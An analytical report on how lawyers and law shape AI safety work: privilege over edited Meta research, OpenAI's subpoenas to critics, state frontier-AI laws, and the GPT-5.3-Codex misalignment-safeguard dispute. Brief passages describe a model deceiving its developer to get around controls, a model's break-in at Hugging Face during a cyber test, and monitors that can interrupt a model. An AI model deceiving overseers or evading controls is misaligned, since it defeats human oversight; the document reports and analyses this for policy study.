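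The judges also looked at different evidence. Kang questioned both sides and accepted sworn statements from the employees, who said that lawyers had never told them to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". Williams declined to consider similar statements when Meta asked her to review her decision. The statements helped Meta, but they don't cover other ways a lawyer can affect research, such as rewording a proposal, dropping a question from a survey or cancelling a study.

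The definition of misconduct probably mattered most. Williams asked whether the lawyers were trying to make Meta's liability harder to establish, while Kang and Kuhl asked whether evidence had been lost or hidden from the court. Kang found that the old drafts survived, which would have defeated the claim under his definition even with a lower standard of proof. Under Williams's definition, the attempt to obscure liability was itself misconduct, so the surviving drafts did not settle the question.

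Kang's approach is easier to apply, since a company knows whether it has kept its drafts, and it allows the ordinary editing that the Chamber described. But it protects the court's access to evidence, while a safety researcher is concerned with whether Meta's executives, the audience for the slides about harmful content, were properly informed. An archived draft lets a plaintiff reconstruct the changes years later, but it doesn't help an executive who saw only the edited slides and had to decide what to do about them. Because the changes have not become public, nobody outside the case can tell whether they removed anything the executives needed to know.

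### Editing evaluation reports at an AI company

Lawyers at AI companies review similar documents, such as Anthropic's system cards. In the earlier example, an engineer's test of a model's safeguards found 8 failures in 100 attempts. She drafts a report for the company's safety reviewers, and a lawyer reads it before they do.

| Lawyer's advice | What the safety reviewers lose | What an opponent in court could probably get |
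|---|---|---|
| Delete "we were negligent to rely on this filter" | An engineer's legal opinion, and a hint that she distrusts the filter | The first draft, if the company kept it |
| Change "8 of 100 attempts" to "a small number of attempts" | The figure they need to judge the safeguards | The first draft and the model's usage logs |
| Cancel a second test with more skilled attackers | Everything the test would have found | Perhaps the plan for the test, but no result |

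Deleting the remark about negligence is ordinary legal work, though a good lawyer would also ask the engineer to describe what is wrong with the filter. Replacing the number is worse, but litigation could expose it. Cancelling the test could do the most harm and is the hardest to expose, because it leaves no result for the company to hand over.

Sattizahn described a case similar to the cancelled test. In his surveys, 44% of virtual reality users reported harm in the previous three weeks. Among those affected, 47% of women said it had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. He alleged that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He blamed the company for the decision but did not say whether a lawyer or a manager made it.

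The judges would differ on whether a lawyer's advice to cancel the test stays secret. Under Kuhl's ruling it probably would, because the ruling covers advice about the direction of future research. Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach it might not, particularly if the engineer's work was already under way and the lawyer mainly wanted to avoid an awkward result. Williams might remove the protection if the company was already facing a lawsuit about the same danger. Trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, so a company cannot know in advance which approach a court will take. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the federal district where Kang and Gonzalez Rogers sit, but they can also be sued elsewhere, as Meta was.

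A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Before then, it may delete old drafts in the ordinary course of business, which would make the comparison Kang relied on impossible. An AI company already facing lawsuits over its chatbots therefore has less freedom to delete drafts about those chatbots than a company with a new product and no complaints.

The crime-fraud exception also has limits once a wrong is complete. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about Meta's AI training, the magistrate judge refused to apply it to one document because the plaintiffs had not argued that the alleged crime was still being planned or carried out when the document was written (Hixson, 2025). If an AI company skips a required test and consults its lawyers only after the release, their advice may stay protected unless the company then uses it to deceive someone.

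### Frank writing or hidden findings

The argument for privilege is that people speak more openly to a lawyer when nobody else will hear. This is a persuasive reason to protect the conversation itself. An engineer who fears that a test result reveals a legal violation should be able to ask a lawyer about it without creating evidence against her employer, partly because the lawyer may tell the company to stop. Williams quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling clients they are "damned fools and should stop".

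The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness is less persuasive for research reports. In the conversations Williams read, lawyers advised researchers to write less or to study something else, and confidentiality did not lead the researchers to write more frankly. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so the promise of secrecy gives researchers little protection.

The Chamber has a stronger argument when it warns that exposure leads to self-censorship. According to Sattizahn, Meta responded to Haugen's disclosure of its research by restricting that research. A company that never studies harm has no findings to leak or hand over, so courts that punish only companies with candid files may encourage others not to look. But privilege did not prevent the restrictions at Meta, and Sattizahn says that the lawyers whose advice was confidential helped enforce them.

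An AI company could instead run its most sensitive tests entirely through lawyers, as companies often do when they investigate a security breach. Engineers might then describe failures bluntly, but the company could not easily share the report with outside evaluators. Legal privilege also might not protect the report if the company's safety framework required the test.

It would be better to let lawyers correct a report but give the safety reviewers both the engineer's draft and the edited version. The reviewers would then see "8 of 100" even if the lawyer preferred other wording. Hiding the draft from reviewers would do little to stop an opponent from showing it to a jury, because once a lawsuit is foreseeable, the company must keep the draft and will probably have to produce it.

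## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Discovery also lets a company subpoena documents from people outside a lawsuit who may hold relevant evidence. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised its plans. They asked one group for every document it had about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that legislators were still debating.

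### How the non-profits became involved

The lawyers used subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. In federal court, a lawyer in the case can sign one without first asking a judge.

OpenAI had some reason to look for Musk's allies. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the company in February 2025, and in April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims alleging that he had "made it his project to take down OpenAI". Court filings described by Fortune (2026) indicate that Musk approached Mark Zuckerberg about assembling investors for the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined it. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June, and on 9 July the court held that discovery about the bid was relevant, according to Quartz.

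In August, OpenAI's lawyers began subpoenaing groups that opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names seven recipients: The Midas Project, Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. Others may have received subpoenas without saying so publicly.

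OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, which had three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode had worked on SB 53 and had filed an amicus brief (a submission by an outsider to help the court) supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On 19 August a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI also sent a personal subpoena to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

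Early press coverage described the demands to Encode as questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin revealed the request about SB 53 on 10 October, after the governor signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he waited because he wanted the debate to be about the bill, not a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

### The nine requests

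Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel and by then its chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the list of requests so that people could judge them. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the list in full. The requests refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that they come from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally.

| Request | Documents OpenAI wanted | Whose involvement it was limited to |
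|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's part in founding Encode | Musk and his associates |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination and communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
| 4 | Donations, loans or investments | Musk and his companies |
| 5 | Every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates | No limit |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No limit |
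| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No limit |
| 8 | An open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk and his associates |
| 9 | The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No limit, but only bids |

Request 7 asks for all documents about the bill, "including" any on coordination with Musk, so it extends to documents that don't involve him. To comply, Encode would have had to hand over emails with legislators who had never dealt with Musk. Calvin said the demands also covered his messages with college students and former OpenAI employees.

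OpenAI's lawyers reportedly wanted Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology to produce everything it had on SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor had vetoed, and on AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI did not mention SB 53 in its subpoena to the Midas Project, but it did ask for the names of all the group's funders and all its documents about OpenAI's governance.

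### Intimidation or an inquiry into funding

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. He wrote that he could have accepted a subpoena to Encode about Musk as a good-faith inquiry, but not a demand for his private communications about legislation.

Johnston made a similar complaint. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He suspected OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm him with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to allow the change.

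Kwon called subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". He argued that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He defended the other subpoenas on the same ground, saying that several groups, some newly formed, had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on aligning it with other standards.

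That last claim is hard to accept as stated. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. However one describes that position, OpenAI had a direct interest in the bill while its lawyers were demanding the other side's correspondence about it.

OpenAI's suspicion about funding had some basis. Musk was trying to damage the company, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a group could share Musk's opposition to the restructuring for its own reasons. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said that all the subpoenaed groups he knew of had publicly criticised Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

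Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, described a broader purpose for the subpoenas. According to Futurism, she said the company wanted to expose funders with direct stakes in its competitors, potentially including the Anthropic investors Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar. OpenAI might reasonably want this information for its public relations, but it is much less relevant to the claim before the court, which was that Musk had harassed the company.

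### Whether the requests were proper discovery

Under the federal rules, discovery must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to what the case needs. A lawyer who issues a subpoena must also take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening the recipient.

Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, if the requests were narrow and well founded. On that view, request 4, about Musk's money, was reasonable. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how even a funding link would matter to the lawsuit.

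Requests 5, 6 and 7 are much harder to defend. OpenAI already had its own governance records, and Page noted that Encode's amicus brief included information about its funding. The First Amendment also gives some protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California shielded a political campaign's internal messages from discovery because disclosure would discourage people from taking part. A party seeking such messages can overcome that protection only by showing that they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

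Kwon defended the breadth of the requests by writing that lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce. That is a fair description of litigation between large companies, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers asked Encode about SB 53 and another group about SB 1047 and AB 501. Somebody must have looked at each group's legislative work to write those requests. A lawyer testing whether Musk was steering Encode might well start with its main campaign, but could have asked only for "communications with Musk or his representatives about SB 53".

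Page also objected to Kwon's claim that Encode had made itself subject to the usual legal process by joining the case. Filing an amicus brief does not make an organisation a party. Page said that non-profits often file such briefs and that it is highly unusual for a company to respond with a subpoena. Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief in the same case. Three of the other subpoenaed groups, including The Midas Project, had not filed one. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups against the restructuring, but anyone can check who filed a brief.

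### What the courts decided and what OpenAI received

No judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the non-profits. The nearest decision concerned Musk's bid. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the bid and Meta's part in it for the time being. The court had earlier allowed such discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

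Calvin cited this as a rebuke to OpenAI's broader conduct in discovery. It shows the court thought OpenAI had gone too far on a closely related subject, and it weakened request 9, which was about the bid. But the judge was not deciding whether Encode had to hand over its emails about SB 53.

The legal process explains why nobody settled that question. The recipient of a document subpoena can send written objections, normally within 14 days, and the other side must then ask a court to enforce the demand or go without the documents. Encode objected and produced nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. The other groups have not said publicly what they produced.

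OpenAI therefore gained little from Encode, and it never had to justify request 7 to a judge. Its decision not to press the point is weak evidence that its lawyers expected to lose, because they may instead have decided that a fight with a three-person charity was not worth the cost or the publicity. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, a finding that did not depend on who funded his supporters.

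Courts can punish abusive subpoenas. In *Mattel v. Walking Mountain Productions* (2003), the same federal appeals court upheld an order that Mattel pay a museum's legal costs over a subpoena that a judge had found to be harassment. But the recipient has to ask for such an order, and that is more legal work for a group that has already won by objecting.

### What the subpoenas cost

A subpoena's recipient has to find a lawyer, search its records and answer each request, even if it produces nothing. Encode found lawyers who worked without charge, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project received less than $75,000 the previous year, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of that. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion, and its own costs would have been negligible. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good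 faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". A watchdog without insurance has to be more careful about publishing anything a company might sue over.

The subpoenas' effect on people's willingness to speak is harder to measure, because anyone they frightened into silence would be unlikely to say so. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, but he and Johnston both criticised OpenAI more prominently afterwards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring.

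Former employees had the most to fear from the subpoenas. The Midas Project's report on OpenAI's history drew on confidential conversations with some of them, and its records of the open letter included signatories' private information. Former OpenAI staff were still bound by confidentiality obligations, so a researcher who had described a safety problem to Johnston could reasonably have worried that OpenAI would read the notes. A court can restrict who sees such documents, but the researcher would not know in advance whether it would. Other researchers might then decide not to talk to outside groups at all, even if OpenAI never obtained any of the documents.

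### Who approves a subpoena

OpenAI has not said who approved the 2025 subpoenas. In a large lawsuit, an outside firm usually drafts the subpoenas and in-house litigation lawyers review them. A sensitive one, such as a demand to a critic or a journalist, would normally go to the general counsel, and perhaps to the policy and communications executives. By August 2026 OpenAI's general counsel was Che Chang, to whom the Alabama Attorney General's Office addressed *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) in an unrelated consumer protection investigation.

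Kwon's replies suggest that the outside firm handled delivery without consulting senior executives, since he had to check with the firm about the deputy's visit. The firm told him that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. But Kwon also wrote that "we wanted to know" about Encode's backers, and he defended the requests after reading them, so OpenAI's leadership supported them even if it had not chosen them.

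Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave like this, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, but he did not consider that much of an excuse. The professional rules support his view. Under the comment to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2, clients usually leave tactics to their lawyers, but lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on concern for third parties who might be harmed. Whether to subpoena a three-person charity was therefore a question for OpenAI as well as its law firm. Rule 4.4 separately forbids lawyers from using methods that have no substantial purpose other than to burden or embarrass someone. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that finding Musk's allies was a substantial purpose.

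Safety staff normally have no say in litigation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews models, and its published procedure gives it no role in deciding whom the company subpoenas. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what its lawyers were doing.

The best-known internal objection came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had earlier opposed parts of the right-to-warn letter. Replying to Calvin in a personal capacity, he wrote that "this doesn’t seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but argued that the company could fight him on what was already public and engage productively on SB 53. He compared the episode to the dispute over exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's most serious crisis. He thought that dispute should have taught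 the company how easily it could lose trust by appearing to target "the little guy".

In 2024 OpenAI apologised for the exit agreements and withdrew most of the terms within days. This time Kwon defended the lawyers' work, and Achiam objected two months after OpenAI had sent the requests, too late to change them.

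## Safety frameworks after they became law

Before 2026, no American law required an AI company to have a safety framework or to follow it. A company that broke its own rules risked little more than bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company's choice between "will" and "may" in its framework can now determine whether it has broken the law.

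### From promise to legal duty

California legislators acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026. They noted in the bill that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough. The law requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, but sets no safety standard for AI models. This duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

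The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protections, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The company sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. If it writes that an outside laboratory "will" test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and then releases one without the test, California's attorney general can now sue. In 2025 journalists could have criticised the company for this. The same release would not violate a framework that said the company "may use outside laboratories where appropriate".

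A company can also lawfully lower its standards, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change a few weeks later.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company at the revenue threshold earns that much in less than 18 hours. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

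New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which borrows much of California's text. Amendments reduced the act's penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
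| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
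| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Who can add detail | The legislature, advised by a state department | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules |

New York's reporting deadline leaves a company less room to delay, because the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief, even if its lawyers have not made a formal decision.

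Lawyers will probably spend more time on whether an event counts as an incident. Both states' definitions cover the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, but only if somebody dies or is injured. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception.

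The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity test and caused no reported injuries, is hard to classify. A lawyer would have to decide whether the model had deceived OpenAI or merely gone unnoticed, and whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" deception. Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws, so the public might never learn how a company answered these questions.

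### False statements, good faith and whistleblowers

Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but neither punishes a company for a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. For example, a company has a defence if an executive relied on an engineer's mistaken report when saying that staff had completed every required test, but probably not if the executive had an email showing that staff had skipped one.

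The exception covers only statements. Neither law has a similar defence for a company that breaks its own framework, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. A company that honestly misreads its framework could therefore be liable for breaking it, even if the exception covers its statements.

A company's best evidence that it interpreted a requirement in good faith might be a memo its legal department wrote before the release. But to rely on that memo in court, the company would normally have to waive attorney-client privilege over the advice, which could expose any doubts its lawyers had expressed.

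SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The company may not use a contract to stop them, which would prohibit the worst features of OpenAI's old exit agreements. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

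These protections do not cover talking to journalists. But they partly close the gap Jacob Hilton pointed out in 2024, because a breach of the legally required framework is now a violation that safety staff can report to the attorney general.

Illinois's governor signed a law in July 2026 that follows the California and New York models, with reporting channels and whistleblower protections (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it). From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The developer hires the auditor, so the arrangement has the same weakness as an internal investigation by outside counsel.

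### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument about whether a company had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was the first to rate an OpenAI model High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical in the company's Preparedness Framework. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

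The Midas Project, the watchdog whose founder OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous summer, then alleged that the company had skipped a required safeguard. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place its protections against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

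The argument depends on one row of a table in the framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires High-standard safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by the company's own staff. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model able to get around its controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction.

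The Midas Project reads the requirement as triggered by High cybersecurity capability alone. The safeguard does not mention autonomy, and the drafters could easily have added a condition, since they attached conditions such as "for external deployment" to other safeguards in the same row. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in this row that involves a model evading the company's controls depends on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

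The ambiguity predated the complaint, so it was not simply an excuse that OpenAI invented afterwards. When the framework appeared in April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the same clause and added the word "probably" to the requirement.

Other parts of the framework, however, support the Midas Project's reading. The disputed clause refers to Appendix C.2, which lists several ways for the company to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is to show through tests that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy would therefore be a way to meet the requirement, and the company would have to make that case in a Safeguards Report. If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, this option would have little purpose in the High cybersecurity row.

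A separate table on research categories is less clear. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This could apply to every such model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. The column is headed "Potential response", so the requirement may not be a firm commitment.

The two readings differ mainly on the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed evidence that the model could not act autonomously, or other safeguards good enough to compensate. On OpenAI's reading, the company needed only to conclude that the condition had not been met. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and expert judgment, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion.

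The evidence on the model's long-range autonomy was mixed, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it. OpenAI reported that the model kept making coherent progress through long attacks, and government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI had rated the model High on cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

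OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed activity only after the event, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI came close to conceding the breach by writing this.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it. His group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

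A court would also have to decide which document the law covers. OpenAI now designates its separate Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document lacks the disputed clause. It is unclear whether the document had that status on 5 February. If it did, OpenAI could argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework did not breach the duty to comply. The rule on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

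Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nothing public shows whether OpenAI's lawyers examined the clause before the release or wrote the explanation in the system card.

Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts raised the same safeguard again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its protections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI now monitors all agentic use of its Astra model for misalignment, including during training, and the monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts the model. This monitoring is much closer to what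 the Midas Project had said the framework required, but OpenAI adopted it after the break-in and has not linked the change to the legal complaint.

### How the companies changed their wording

OpenAI and Anthropic began rewriting their frameworks before any of these laws existed. They published reasons for most of the changes that loosened a commitment, as Anthropic did when it extended its testing deadline in 2024.

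| Company and version | Earlier commitment | Later wording | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability | Handles it outside the framework, through usage policies and investigations | It does not fit the definition of severe harm and needs solutions across society |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Tracked nuclear and radiological capabilities | Studies them as a research category | Full study needs classified information, and physical barriers remain high |
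| OpenAI, version 2 | Planned safety drills | "Deprioritize" drills | Continuous adversarial testing is more durable |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Gives up the general promise to pause alone | One company stopping while rivals continue may not make the world safer |

The clearest case of a dropped threshold is persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), set the Critical level at a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI argued that society as a whole has to deal with AI persuasion. Zvi replied that society could not cope with a model that powerful, and that a company should start measuring a risk before it becomes a problem. His objection is strong against dropping the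 Critical threshold but weaker against moving ordinary political spam to another team.

OpenAI also gave itself more room to respond to competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. A lawyer would see the public acknowledgment as the easiest condition to enforce, because outsiders can check whether the company made one.

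Anthropic's version 3.0 changed more. The company's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of them. Version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also moved many plans into a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic promised to grade itself on but did not treat as firm commitments. The company explained that the science behind its thresholds was less clear than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

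Version 3.0 also added obligations, including regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review of them, so readers learn more about the risks Anthropic takes but can no longer rely on its old promise to stop.

None of these published explanations mentions legal liability. Anthropic released version 3.0 about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is not evidence that the law caused the release. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, so loosening its voluntary policy did not in itself loosen that document.

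The procedure for updating OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention lawyers. The only documented legal role is the legal department's oversight of updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says it designed this document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. This division shows that legal exposure influenced how the company organised its commitments, but it is not evidence that a lawyer removed any of them.

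### Vaguer promises or kept promises

Liability could make frameworks vaguer. A lawyer who knows that the attorney general can sue over a broken promise has a reason to suggest "appropriate safeguards" instead of a named test. OpenAI lists specific safeguards for each level of capability in its Preparedness Framework, but in its Frontier Governance Framework it promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risk to acceptable levels. It also plans to settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by writing the narrower reading into future versions.

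The rule against false statements could also encourage silence, since a company that says nothing about a danger cannot mislead anyone about it. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on LessWrong, one reader pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another thought the penalty for false statements was worthwhile as long as the law also forced companies to say something detailed, which they thought SB 53 probably did.

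The opposite prediction is that companies will keep more of their promises. Before 2026, a regulatory counsel who noticed a skipped test could only warn the chief executive that it might embarrass the company. Now the lawyer can say that the release would be unlawful, and may also have a professional duty to report it up the chain. Safety staff have their own legal channel for raising concerns, and executives who publicly claim to have complied need evidence to support the claim.

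Legal duties can also widen a framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework adopts the lower thresholds in California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also lists "harmful manipulation", which covers some of the persuasion risks OpenAI had dropped in 2025, because the European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes that category. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, so the category has no measurable threshold for now.

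The fines alone are too small to support either prediction. Suppose a company has a one in 20 chance of breaking a specific promise in any release, and the attorney general has a one in five chance of discovering the breach and winning the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected penalty is $10,000 per release, which is probably less than a law firm would charge to review the framework. The company has more to lose from an investigation, the documents that come out in discovery, and lawsuits by injured people who cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

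Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how specific the law requires companies to be. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" gives the regulator grounds to reject an empty framework, and the regulator can ask for more by writing rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies that rulemaking power as a major difference from California. Illinois's auditors will also need specific commitments, since they can check whether a company ran a named test but can hardly fail a company whose framework promises only "appropriate" measures.

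The early evidence fits both predictions. Companies are putting what they are sure they can do into the legally binding document and keeping their more demanding plans in a voluntary one. They will probably keep the binding promises more often, partly because those promises are less demanding.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

State laws hold companies to rules they wrote themselves, but the federal government did not rely on any company's framework when it stopped a release in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Al Habtoor Research Centre noted that the order stated it created no mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic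 withdraw its two most capable models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Chatbot companies do not normally check their customers' citizenship, so such a ban can force a company to cut off everyone until it finds a way to identify foreign users.

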